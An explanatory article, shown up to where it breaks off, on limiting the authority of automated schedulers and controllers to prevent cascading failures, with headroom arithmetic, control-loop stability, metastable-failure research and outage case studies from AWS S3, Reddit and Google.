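# Limiting the authority of automated optimisers in control and scheduling systems to prevent cascading failures

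## What does it mean to bound an automated optimiser's authority?

An automated system's authority is what it can change in the system it runs, and how much, how fast, how often and how widely it can change it. An authority limit restricts those changes, and the automated system cannot alter the limit. Engineers place such limits on software in data centres, power grids, aircraft and markets because the software can act on many components within seconds, and one wrong action can make other parts fail in turn.

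Much control and scheduling software consists of optimisers, programs that repeatedly choose actions to improve a stated measure such as cost, speed or the use of capacity. A scheduler assigns work to machines, crews or time slots, and is often an optimiser. A controller measures a system and acts on it to keep it near a target. Some controllers, such as thermostats, are not usually considered optimisers.

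### A scheduler that switches off idle servers

A hypothetical company has 1,200 servers, 400 in each of three buildings. In the evening its customers send enough work to keep 800 servers fully busy, and at night enough for 400. A scheduler reads the load every few minutes, packs the work onto fewer machines when demand falls, and switches off the rest to save money.

The scheduler belongs to the company's control plane, and the servers' work for customers belongs to its data plane. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, a guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, defines the control plane as the machinery that changes a system by adding, deleting or modifying resources, and the data plane as the daily work of those resources. Control planes tend to have more components and so are more likely to fail, so Amazon's engineers build the data plane to keep working without them.

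### Why software took over from administrators

In *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity*, the reliability engineer Laura Nolan (2019) describes how most administrators worked a decade earlier. They set up servers by hand, or with a tool that a person started, and provided enough machines for the busiest hour plus a margin. Changes were either deliberate or caused by a failure. Nolan acknowledges that small systems run this way could be very dependable, because changes were rare and easy to undo. But the approach scaled poorly, because in a large fleet hardware failures become common, repair work grows with the number of machines, and organisations push for fewer idle ones.

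Companies handed software the administrators' jobs of starting servers, replacing failed ones, restarting programs, applying settings and choosing which machines receive traffic. In her March 2024 talk *How we went from being astronauts to being mission control*, Nolan calls the resulting pattern the dynamic control plane and says it arises "in order to address global optimisation problems".

The pattern usually has four parts. In the imagined company, the servers form the service pool, and a signal aggregator in each building collects their load figures. A global controller uses the figures from all three buildings to choose the cheapest set of servers to keep running, and a local controller in each building carries out that decision. Much of the saving comes from the global controller, because it can count a free server in one building as cover for another, while three separate schedulers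 would each need to keep their own spare machines for emergencies.

Nolan says these systems lower costs by using machines more fully, keep staff work from growing in step with the fleet, and recover from routine hardware faults without human help. But a controller that optimises across all buildings must be able to command all of them, and operators no longer change the system directly. Nolan compares these operators to mission control during the Apollo 13 accident, when the controllers had detailed telemetry but were confused, while the astronauts had felt a jolt and could see oxygen venting. She advises engineers to use regional controllers where they can, but concedes that some jobs, such as balancing load between data centres, are global by nature. Her evidence is a handful of published outage reports, which show how such systems fail but give no failure rate to compare with that of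 hand-run systems.

### How one loss becomes many

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on reliability engineering, defines a cascading failure as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback". Suppose that in the evening the scheduler cuts supply to match demand exactly, leaving 800 servers running, about 267 in each of three buildings. If one building then loses power, the remaining 533 or so servers receive 50% more work than they can handle. They slow down and some crash, which moves their work to the servers still running and makes those crash sooner. According to the chapter, overload can spread through a whole service in a couple of minutes, because load balancers and schedulers may act very quickly.

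The company can guard against this by keeping headroom, which is unused capacity that lets the system absorb a loss. When Amazon's engineers run a service across three zones, they provide 50 per cent more capacity than the load needs. Each zone then works at 66 per cent of its tested level, and any two can carry the full load. The imagined company would need to keep all 1,200 servers on in the evening to do the same. The extra 400 look like waste in a usage report, and a scheduler that measures only cost will switch them off.

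Each building is a failure domain, a set of components that one fault can bring down together. *CAPA*, a paper by Liu, Scott and colleagues on how Google protects its data-centre networks, lists shared software control, along with shared power and cooling, among the things that can define a failure domain. By that definition, the three buildings form a single failure domain even though they have separate power lines, because one scheduler controls them all. The scheduler's blast radius, the part of the system that one of its faulty actions can damage, is the whole company.

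Losing the scheduler might do less harm than keeping a faulty one. A system "fails static" when it keeps running on its last known good settings after it has lost its controller or can no longer trust the controller's data. If the scheduler crashed, the servers that were on would stay on. This gives time to respond, though not always much. In Google's outage of June 2019, Nolan recounts, the network ran for several minutes without its control software and then lost capacity.

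### Five measures of authority

The company could limit five aspects of the scheduler's authority: the size of a single action, the rate of actions, the number of failure domains they touch, their repetition, and the lowest state they may produce.

| Measure | Limit on the scheduler | What the limit forbids | What it lets through on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 servers per command | One command that switches off a building | Sixty such commands in a minute |
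| Rate | 120 servers per hour | Emptying the fleet within minutes | Emptying it in ten hours |
| Scope | One building at a time | Switching off servers in all three buildings at once | Emptying the buildings one after another |
| Repetition | 600 switch-offs per day, counting servers that have since come back on | Switching the same servers off and on all day (the hourly limit would permit 2,880 switch-offs) | 600 switch-offs at the wrong time of day |
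| Lowest state | 600 servers running | Any switch-off that leaves fewer than 600 running | A fall to 600 in the evening, when the work needs 800 |

A rate limit caps how much the scheduler can do in an hour, but it resets every hour, so small actions can still add up to a large change. A cumulative limit caps that total, however slowly the actions come. A capacity floor sets the lowest permitted state, so losses that the scheduler did not cause also reduce how much it may switch off. If the floor allows 600 servers to be off and technicians have already taken 300 out for repair, the scheduler may switch off only 300 more.

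If the load figures wrongly dropped to near zero at the evening peak, a scheduler without limits would switch off nearly all the servers within minutes. Under the limits in the table, the fleet would shrink by 120 servers an hour and take three hours and twenty minutes to fall to the 800 that the service needs, which would give staff time to notice. The floor of 600 alone would not save the service, because it is below the 800 needed. A floor of 800 would, but this tighter limit would also reduce the scheduler's savings, because the company could then switch off only 400 servers at night instead of 600.

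Real systems have limits of the same form. An autoscaler is a controller that adds and removes servers as load changes. The example in *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) keeps at least three servers running and waits 120 seconds after each change. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) gives two sample rules from Google: automation may retire at most 1 per cent of a data centre's load balancers of a certain type in an hour, and at most 5 per cent of its content-delivery machines may be rebooting at once. Engineers at Twitter had each server cluster's owner define the minimum resources an operation must leave in place.

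If the program that computes a change also enforces the minimum, one bug can break both the computation and the check. Google and Twitter put the check in a separate service. Safety filters, components that change or block a controller's unsafe actions, are likewise separate from the controller.

### Why a better objective, more testing or human approval is not enough

In an article on the USENIX site, Google's reliability engineers list four things any controller needs: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. While a better objective improves the goal, an authority limit restricts the means of acting, so it can hold when the goal, the model or the observation is wrong.

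The company might, for instance, add a heavy penalty for overload to the scheduler's objective. This would make the scheduler less likely to use up headroom, but it would not protect against a falsely low load reading, because the scheduler would calculate the penalty from that same reading and get zero.

Testing finds the faults that testers thought to look for, under the conditions they tested. Perot and Schulman describe a script that Google used to send retired network switches for decommissioning. The data it relied on changed, and the script began to match every switch that was balancing traffic into the data centres. Luckily, the switches kept working because they had received no notice that they were retired. Nolan thinks it is probably impossible to work out all the interactions between several control planes acting on one system, even when each is working correctly.

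Human approval can fail as a safeguard because nobody is checking. Google runs a program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, according to the USENIX article, this program received wrong usage data for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it notified no one. The cut then took effect, and a significant outage followed. A cap on the size of any one cut would have reduced the damage even if nobody noticed the cut.

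Liu and colleagues aim for a network whose availability does not depend on the good intentions of every engineer and operator. Dozens of teams maintain parts of Google's data-centre networks, and holding all of these teams to the strictest practice would slow their work, so the company instead enforces a few rules at a point through which changes must pass.

Such rules cannot make an optimiser take a required action. A cap on switching servers off, for example, does not help if the scheduler fails to switch them back on in the morning. The USENIX article lists omitting a required action as one of four ways in which control can be unsafe. The others are taking a wrong or inadequate action, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too soon or going on too long.

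### Three causes to keep apart

When automation takes a system down, the cause is seldom clear from the outage alone. An optimiser may have pursued its objective too hard, ordinary automation may have acted on a wrong input, or a tool may have carried out a person's command over too wide an area.

The imagined scheduler shows hard optimisation when it switches off the spare servers even though its load figures are correct and it has no bugs. It does so because its objective counts only cost and leaves out what that headroom is for.

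Google's quota program was also an optimiser, but its accident counts as a wrong-input failure because the program did what its designers intended with a false number. Reddit's outage of August 2016 was similar. Staff had switched off the site's autoscaler while they moved the data store that supplied its input. Another program switched the autoscaler back on, and it then shut down most of the site. Nolan points out that no single part of the system was broken.

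Perot and Schulman describe a human command that went wrong in Google's content delivery network, the machines that hold copies of files close to users. An engineer tried to send one rack of these machines for disk erasure, but a bug in the query selected every machine in the network, and the manual clean-up took two days. Accidents can also happen without a bug. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) lists a mistyped cluster name and the wrong terminal window among the ways a Google engineer can accidentally affect a live cluster. A speaker at a USENIX conference (2024) blamed such outages on the control plane and its interface, not the operator.

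Redesigning the objective would not have prevented any of these accidents at Google and Reddit, so citing them as runaway optimisation leads engineers to repair the wrong part of the system. It is also hard to say how common each cause is. Liu and colleagues trace at least 58 per cent of Google's data-centre network outages since 2018 to management operations, but that category includes both automated workflows and people's commands.

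An authority limit can work against all three causes because it checks the action, whatever the reason for it. Perot and Schulman drew that lesson from their two accidents, which had completely different root causes but the same "mechanism of destruction". Engineers disagree about whether the limit should also apply to people. Nolan (2019), in *What breaks our systems*, proposes a service that restricts automation but not human operators, yet the erasure of Google's content delivery network began with an engineer's manual request.

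## Why does optimising close to capacity let one failure cause others?

An optimiser that minimises only cost will cut slack in timetables and spare margin on power lines, just as it switches off idle servers. For servers and timetables, simple arithmetic shows how much protection against a cascade this removes. The effect is harder to calculate when controllers are involved, because their response to an overload can prolong or spread it. For whole power grids, the mathematics is statistical, and researchers disagree about how much it explains.

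### Lost headroom

Suppose that n identical servers share their work evenly and that each runs at a share u of its capacity. If k servers fail, the other n − k take over their work, and each of them then runs at

u·n / (n − k).

If k of n equally loaded servers fail and the rest share their work evenly, the load on each remaining server rises from u to nu/(n − k), where u is the fraction of its capacity in use before the failure. The remaining servers are overloaded once k is greater than n(1 − u). A fleet of 100 servers running at 60% load can therefore lose 40 without overloading the rest, but at 90% load it can lose only 10.

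A company with enough work to fill 60 servers could run 100 servers at 60% load or 67 at about 90%. The smaller fleet needs a third fewer machines, but it can lose only seven and still handle the work. Power-grid operators apply the same arithmetic when they require the grid to survive the loss of any single element.

The formula understates the risk, because servers slow down before they reach full load. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average request takes 1/(1 − u) times as long as it would on an idle server, which is 2.5 times as long at 60% load and 10 times at 90%. If 5 of the 100 servers in the first fleet fail, the load on the others rises from 60% to 63%, and this multiple rises from 2.5 to 2.7. In the second fleet, the same failure raises the load from 90% to 95% and the multiple from 10 to 19, so the fleet may miss its deadlines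 although no server has reached its limit.

Once servers pass their limit, they complete less work than before. In an example from Google's chapter on cascading failures, a cluster that normally handles 1,000 requests a second takes over a failed neighbour's traffic and receives 1,200. Its servers run out of resources and crash or miss deadlines, so the number of requests they complete falls well below 1,000 a second. Slow requests stay in memory longer, which leaves less memory for everything else. Programs in languages such as Java then spend more processor time freeing unused memory, which slows requests further.

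Stopping a cascade therefore requires much lower traffic than preventing one. Suppose a service was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. According to Google, cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are down or restarting and the few healthy ones receive all the traffic. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000. Google recommends capacity planning but warns that it cannot prevent every cascade, since an outage can disable more of the infrastructure than planned.

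### Lost time in a timetable

In a timetable, headroom is buffer, the time that planners add between trips so that a late vehicle can catch up. Suppose an aircraft lands 60 minutes late and each later leg has 15 minutes of buffer. The next three legs run 45, 30 and 15 minutes late, and the fourth is on time. With only 5 minutes of buffer per leg, the next eleven legs run late, the first by 55 minutes and each one after that by 5 minutes less. The total delay across the later legs rises from 90 minutes to 330.

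This cut in buffer frees 80 minutes a day for an aircraft that flies eight legs, perhaps enough for another short flight. On days without a long delay, the tighter timetable looks better by any measure of aircraft use.

The example follows a single aircraft. At a real airline, the aircraft, its crew and its connecting passengers may be due on different flights, so one late arrival can delay several departures. The number of late flights can then grow from one step to the next even while each delay gets shorter. Limits on working hours also mean that a crew that is late enough cannot fly the next leg, and the delay becomes a cancellation.

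### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

During a winter storm in December 2022, Southwest Airlines lost the ability to match crews with aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. The department penalised it for breaches of consumer-protection law, such as late refunds and missing flight notices, and closed an inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without a finding. Southwest disputed many of the department's findings (Fortune, 2023). The main accounts of the technical causes are US Senate testimony from the airline and its pilots' union, both interested parties.

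Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, said in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the storm stopped nearly all flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of the flight crews begin and end their duties. Crews usually work three-day assignments, so a cancelled first flight left later flights without a crew. Staff then cancelled more flights at short notice, faster than the schedulers could update the crew records. The crew software kept running, but it could not reassign people without up-to-date records. On 26 December the airline decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, and it returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

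Murray (2023), testifying for the union in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, put more blame on the software and on years of underinvestment. He said that Baker, the optimiser that rearranges aircraft and passengers, took little account of crews, and that SkySolver, the separate crew tool, could contradict Baker's plans. He added that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that the problem was how Southwest had combined its systems.

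Both accounts describe crew software that was overwhelmed. It did not exceed its intended role, and limiting its authority would not have helped. Of the three causes distinguished here, a wrong input fits best, because the crew records were out of date. Baker may have optimised too narrowly, but that claim is based on the union's testimony.

### Corrections based on old measurements

Controllers normally make a disturbance smaller. Let x(t) be the deviation from a target at step t, for example the number of servers running beyond what the load needs. At each step, the controller removes g times the deviation that it measures. Engineers call g the gain. If the measurement is up to date,

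x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t) = (1 − g)·x(t).

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − g, so the deviation shrinks towards zero if 1 − g is between −1 and 1, which means the gain g must be between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes the deviation in one step. A gain of 1.2 overcorrects, but the new deviation is only a fifth as large.

If the measurement is one step old, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1).

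If each step multiplies the deviation by some number r, the rule becomes r² − r + g = 0, whose two roots multiply to g. For g above 1/4, the roots are complex numbers of size √g, so the deviation swings back and forth, and the swings shrink only if g is below 1. For g between 0 and 1/4, the roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation fades without swinging. The rule is therefore stable only for g between 0 and 1.

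The table follows both rules with a gain of 1.2, after a fleet that was on target suddenly has ten servers too many.

| Step | Deviation, fresh measurement | Deviation, measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 |

With the old measurement, the controller does nothing at first, because its reading still shows no excess. It then switches off 12 servers, which leaves the fleet two short. At the next step its reading still shows an excess of ten, so it switches off another 12. By step 9 the fleet is about 25 servers short, and the swings keep growing.

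A longer delay requires a lower gain. If the measurement is two steps old, the gain must stay below about 0.62. However, a lower gain also corrects a genuine shortage more slowly. The controller can also wait after each change so that the effect has time to show up in the measurements, as in Nolan's example of an autoscaler that pauses for 120 seconds.

How much harm the swings do depends on headroom. A shortfall of 14 servers is harmless when the fleet's target includes 20 spares. If an optimiser has cut the spares to five, the same shortfall overloads the service, and the overload can start a cascade of its own.

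### Failures that outlast their trigger

Some overloads continue after their cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls these metastable failures. They need a trigger, which temporarily overloads the system, and a sustaining loop, in which the system's own reactions keep it overloaded. A system at low load recovers from the trigger by itself, but one at higher load may work normally for months and still be vulnerable.

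*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the loop with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Background work temporarily reduces its capacity to 600. Requests begin to fail, the clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background work ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the retries keep the service overloaded. The service could have handled the doubling only if its normal load had been below 500, so having 30% of its capacity to spare was not enough.

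Retries multiply when several layers of software each repeat a failed request. If three layers each make up to four attempts, one user's request can reach the lowest layer 64 times. Google advises engineers to lengthen the wait between attempts, vary it at random, and cap retries across a whole server process, for instance at 60 a minute. The cap limits client software, which can bring down a service even though it cannot change the service's settings.

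Operators accept this vulnerability because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic, the same database can support a service receiving 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. The clients that retry their requests are ordinary automation, but someone's optimisation made the failure possible.

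Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They describe 22 at 11 organisations, 21 of them from public reports, and give an insider's account of a failure at Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, and around 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. In more than 55% of the cases, engineers had to shed load, by refusing or slowing requests, before the system recovered. The longest outage, at IBM, lasted more than three days. In October 2025, Amazon's server manager also collapsed under a backlog it could not clear.

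These numbers show that metastable failures happen at large and small companies and can be severe. They can't be used to estimate a rate, because companies mostly publish reports about serious outages, and the researchers had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a sustaining loop was present. The survey's table of incidents also omits load levels, so it can't show how much running close to capacity raised the risk. The same researchers obtained more direct evidence by reproducing metastable failures in test applications. Systems were vulnerable to different degrees, and whether one entered a metastable failure depended on its vulnerability and on the size and duration of the trigger.

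The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the 2021 paper but thought it overstated its novelty. He wrote that control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well. Researchers also disagree about what defines metastable failures. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is only a symptom, and that some metastable failures show up as endless oscillation instead.

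Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate a retry storm in which a server can process 35 requests per step and receives 30, and clients repeat any request still unanswered after four steps. The backlog clears after a small surge, but after a larger one it grows without end because the server spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered. They argue that the server could avoid this without extra capacity by keeping original requests in a separate queue and serving them first, which would make headroom one defence among several.

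Predicting the danger before an outage is harder. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and imitation services to estimate the conditions that make a service vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose. Operators could use such estimates to decide how much spare capacity an optimiser must leave unused, but the estimates' accuracy will depend on how closely the model matches the real service.

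### Control loops that destabilise each other

A controller that is stable by itself can become unstable when it runs alongside another. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) gives the hypothetical example of an application company that rents two virtual servers from a cloud provider. Once a minute, the company's load balancer moves traffic towards the less busy server. The provider's power optimiser also runs once a minute, raising the processor speed of busy machines and lowering that of idle ones. Neither company knows about the other's control loop.

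Suppose server 1 becomes slightly busier than server 2. The load balancer moves some traffic away from it, and the power optimiser speeds it up. Either response alone would have been enough, but together they push server 1 further below its target than it had been above it. In the next minute, both controllers therefore make a larger correction in the other direction. Eventually all the traffic swings between the two servers, and half the capacity is always idle.

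The earlier equation shows how this can happen even with fresh measurements. If two controllers each have a gain of 1.2, either one alone shrinks a deviation of 10 to −2. When both act on the same deviation at once, their gains add up to 2.4, which is outside the stable range. Each step then multiplies the deviation by −1.4, so it goes from 10 to −14, 19.6 and −27.4. Two controllers with gains below 1 would be safe together, but three might not be, so an engineer who does not know how many other loops exist cannot choose a safe gain.

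Classical control theory offers ways to coordinate several loops, but Ford points out that most assume one designer who can describe the whole system. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep their control methods secret from each other. Ford calls his example "contrived" and presents the paper as speculative.

Later incidents make the idea more credible. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recount one from earlier research, in which the air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it, but a load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The two programs affected each other through temperature, which designers of load balancers seldom model.

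They also analysed an internal report from a large gaming platform, where a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they failed to send heartbeats, the regular signals that show a server is working. The manager treated them as crashed, put them to sleep and woke others to replace them. Servers went to sleep faster than their replacements woke, so the remaining servers became even busier and missed their own heartbeats. The replacements were also overloaded once they started. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. This was ordinary automation acting on a wrong input, since the manager did not distinguish overloaded servers from crashed ones.

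Farahbakhsh and colleagues look for such loops by giving each component a "potential", a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and larger the further it is from one. A component's own actions never raise its own potential. The danger comes from a ring of components in which each can raise the next one's potential or stop it from falling. They prove that if components can settle whenever their neighbours do, a system without such a ring cannot have a metastable failure. A system with such a ring may still be safe, because a failure also requires the harmful actions to keep happening before the helpful ones take effect.

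The redesign for the gaming platform therefore changes the order of events. The cluster manager sends the wake-up command at once but delays the matching sleep command by longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. The delay limits when the manager may use its authority, and it works even if nobody has discovered that busy servers miss heartbeats. The proof assumes that commands arrive reliably and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Because it covers only a model of the incident, it does not show how the redesigned manager would perform on the platform.

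### Highly optimised tolerance

The examples so far explain individual failures. Researchers have also asked why so many engineered systems occasionally have failures far larger than usual. Failure sizes in these systems often seem to follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of size makes a failure rarer by the same factor. Very large failures are then uncommon, but much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

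The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) that design itself produces the pattern. They argued that a designer with limited resources protects the system well against common hazards and poorly against rare ones, so the rare ones do great damage.

Carlson and Doyle treat design as an optimisation problem. In a simple version, hazard i strikes with probability pᵢ, the designer allocates an amount rᵢ of protection against it, and each strike causes a loss of 1/rᵢ. The designer minimises the expected loss, the sum of all pᵢ/rᵢ, while the total protection stays fixed. At the optimum, moving a little protection from one hazard to another brings no gain, so pᵢ/rᵢ² is the same for every hazard. Protection is therefore proportional to √pᵢ and the loss per strike to 1/√pᵢ, so a hazard that is 100 times rarer does ten times as much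 damage when it strikes. Carlson and Doyle show that other loss functions change the exponent, and that power-law tails appear for several different distributions of hazards.

An example with two hazards shows the drawback of this design. Hazard A strikes 100 times in a century, hazard B strikes once, and the designer has 11 units of protection to divide between them.

| Design | Protection against A | Protection against B | Loss per century as forecast | Loss if the frequencies are swapped |
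|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 10 | 1 | 11 | 100.1 |
| Equal shares | 5.5 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

The optimised design loses 40% less than equal shares if the forecast is right, but more than five times as much if the frequencies are reversed. Carlson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile".

They showed the same effect in a model forest on a grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. If trees grow at random places, the yield is greatest when they fill about 59% of the grid, because beyond that point one connected patch spans the forest and a single spark can burn most of it. An optimised forest can be much denser, with firebreaks concentrated where sparks are frequent. It yields more wood, but a gap in a firebreak or a change in where the sparks fall can cause enormous fires.

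The theory assumes that the designer knows the probabilities and cares only about the average loss. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer disputed the second assumption in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002). They showed that a designer who gives extra weight to large losses can greatly reduce the chance of a ruinous event while giving up little average performance. On their account, optimisation makes a system prone to disaster when the objective treats one enormous loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total. But a design optimised for a different objective would still depend on the forecast of hazards, and in the two-hazard example a wrong forecast causes most of the harm.

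### Critical loading and blackouts

In *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (2005), Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman examine overall load as a cause of large failures. They model a system of identical components with random loads. A component fails when its load passes a fixed limit, and each failure adds the same small amount of load to every other component.

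Suppose there are 100 components, with loads spread evenly between some minimum and full capacity, and each failure adds 0.4% of capacity to the load on each of the others. At an average load of 60%, the loads range from 20% to 100%, so each failure overloads 0.5 other components on average. Those failures cause more in turn, giving an average of two failures in total, including the initial one. The same calculation, which ignores that the components eventually run out, gives the following averages for higher loads.

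| Average load | Further failures caused directly by each failure | Total failures per initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 80% | 1.00 | No finite average |

The critical load, here 80%, is the load at which each failure causes one more on average. Raising the load from 60% to 70% adds one failure to the average cascade, while raising it from 75% to 78% adds six. Near the critical load, cascade sizes follow a power law, and above it a single failure has a real chance of bringing down the whole system. If an optimiser raised the load step by step, the risk would change little for a long time and then increase steeply.

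This abstract model leaves out the electrical laws that determine which lines take up a failed line's power, and the operators who can intervene. The same group also built a model with a network of lines and generators, in which power flows follow a simplified version of those laws. Demand grows slowly from year to year, and after each blackout the utilities strengthen the lines that were overloaded. In *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), Dobson, Carreras, Newman and Vickie Lynch report that these opposing pressures can bring the simulated grid close to its critical load and keep it there. This happens without any single optimiser, because growing demand uses up spare margin and engineers restore it only where a failure has exposed a weakness.

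If they are right, some measures that prevent small blackouts may make large ones more frequent. This can happen in their simulations because the grid then runs with higher loads before anything forces an upgrade. The result depends on the assumption that utilities respond mainly to past blackouts, but real planners also add capacity in advance. The simulations also use simplified power flows, which leave out voltage collapse and the fast electrical swings that contribute to many large blackouts.

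The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. The group found heavy tails in records of 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman later tested the sizes of 211 US blackouts in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). A power law fitted acceptably, but the data could not rule out other skewed distributions, such as the log-normal, which can arise without a critical point.

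Both theories predict a power law, so even a perfect one would not show which is right. The grid needs more protection against rare events if blackouts are large because engineers prepared for the wrong hazards, but it needs more spare capacity everywhere if they are large because the whole grid runs near a critical load. Records of how failures spread could help to separate the two explanations, and Dobson has since used a utility's outage records to estimate how many further line failures each failure causes.

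## What happened when cloud automation could act on too much at once?

Unlike statistics on past blackouts, cloud companies' reports on their own outages often show what a particular controller did during a failure, sometimes to the minute. In five outages between 2016 and 2025, a tool or an automated system acted on far more of a service than its engineers intended. Most accounts of these outages come from the operators, who know the systems best but have reputations to protect. They seldom publish the size of the limits they add afterwards.

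### A mistyped command at Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is a cloud storage service that many other Amazon Web Services (AWS) services depend on. On 28 February 2017, engineers were investigating a slow billing system in S3's Northern Virginia region. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, one of them followed a standard procedure and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing uses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the tool removed more servers than intended.

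Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index records where S3 stores every object in the region, so nobody can read, list, write or delete anything without it. The placement subsystem allocates space for new objects and works only when the index does. Both lost so much capacity that they had to restart completely, and S3 could not serve requests during the restarts.

AWS had designed S3 to lose a good deal of capacity with little effect on customers, and its engineers routinely removed and replaced servers. But they had not fully restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. The restart and the checks on stored metadata took longer than they expected. By 12:26 the index had recovered enough capacity for customers to read, list and delete again. They could write again by 1:54, more than four hours after the command. For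 the first two hours AWS could not update individual services on its public status page, because the program for updating it depended on S3.

The tool had neither a rate limit nor a capacity floor. AWS has since changed it to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. Such a floor works even if nobody notices the mistake, but it has to cover every subsystem. A floor on the billing subsystem alone could have let this command through, because the command removed servers that belonged to other subsystems.

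AWS also began to audit its other tools for similar checks and brought forward a plan to divide the index into more cells, small partitions that engineers can test and restart separately. It wrote that the new safeguards would prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event. This is plausible, but AWS does not state in the report how many servers the command removed, how fast the tool may now work or what the minimum is, so outsiders cannot judge the safety margin.

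The cause was a person's command that a tool carried out too widely. The remedies AWS listed were all changes to tools and systems.

### An autoscaler that restarted during a migration at Reddit

Six months earlier, on 11 August 2016, Reddit's staff had switched off the program that could do the damage as a precaution, but it came back on. Neil Williams described how this happened in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, a talk about the systems whose development he led.

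Reddit's night-time traffic is about half its daytime traffic. Its autoscaler removed servers in quiet hours to save money, added them when traffic rose and replaced any that died. To find out which servers were alive, the autoscaler read a list in a data store called ZooKeeper, where a small program on each server registered itself. The staff wanted to move ZooKeeper to a new network, and they planned to do it in four steps:

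1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster in the new network.
2. Stop the autoscaler.
3. Redirect the program on each server to the new cluster.
4. Redirect the autoscaler to the new cluster and restart it.

They were about a third of the way through the third step when Puppet, a tool that regularly restores machines to their specified settings, made its half-hourly run and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old list, from which the redirected servers had disappeared, so it treated them as dead and terminated about a third of Reddit's servers. (Some retellings say it shut down most of the site.) Because the autoscaler terminated every redirected server, Reddit could have lost almost all its servers if Puppet had run near the end of the migration.

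Ordinary servers were fairly easy to replace because the autoscaler started new ones by itself. But the autoscaler also managed the cache servers, whose replacements started empty, so the databases received more requests than they could handle. Educative's *Outage Amplification* reports an outage of about 90 minutes, followed by another 90 minutes of degraded service. The Register (2016) likewise reported that the servers took three hours to return to normal, although it wrote that ZooKeeper, not the autoscaler, had come back on.

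Williams concluded that any program able to terminate servers should first check whether it is about to terminate a large share of them. By the end of 2017, Reddit was building an autoscaler that will not act on large numbers of servers at once. It also measures health by whether the service is working, whereas the old one relied on a program on each machine. Williams gave no threshold, but with a cap of 5% of the fleet per hour, for example, the old autoscaler would have needed more than six hours to terminate a third of the servers. The cap would have worked despite the false data, but it would also delay replacements if a third of the servers really had died.

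Reddit's autoscaler terminated these servers because its health data were wrong. Although it was an optimiser meant partly to save money, it would have terminated them even if they had cost nothing to run. The staff had also turned it off in a way that another program, Puppet, could reverse. Williams suggested that an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script would have kept it harmless when Puppet restarted it.

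### A staged rollout at Google Compute Engine

Rate limits give people time to react, but that time helps only if they can recognise the damage. On 11 April 2016, Google Compute Engine, which rents virtual machines, lost almost all incoming internet traffic in every region for 18 minutes. Google had been rolling out the faulty configuration gradually, and by then its engineers had been investigating the symptoms for almost an hour.

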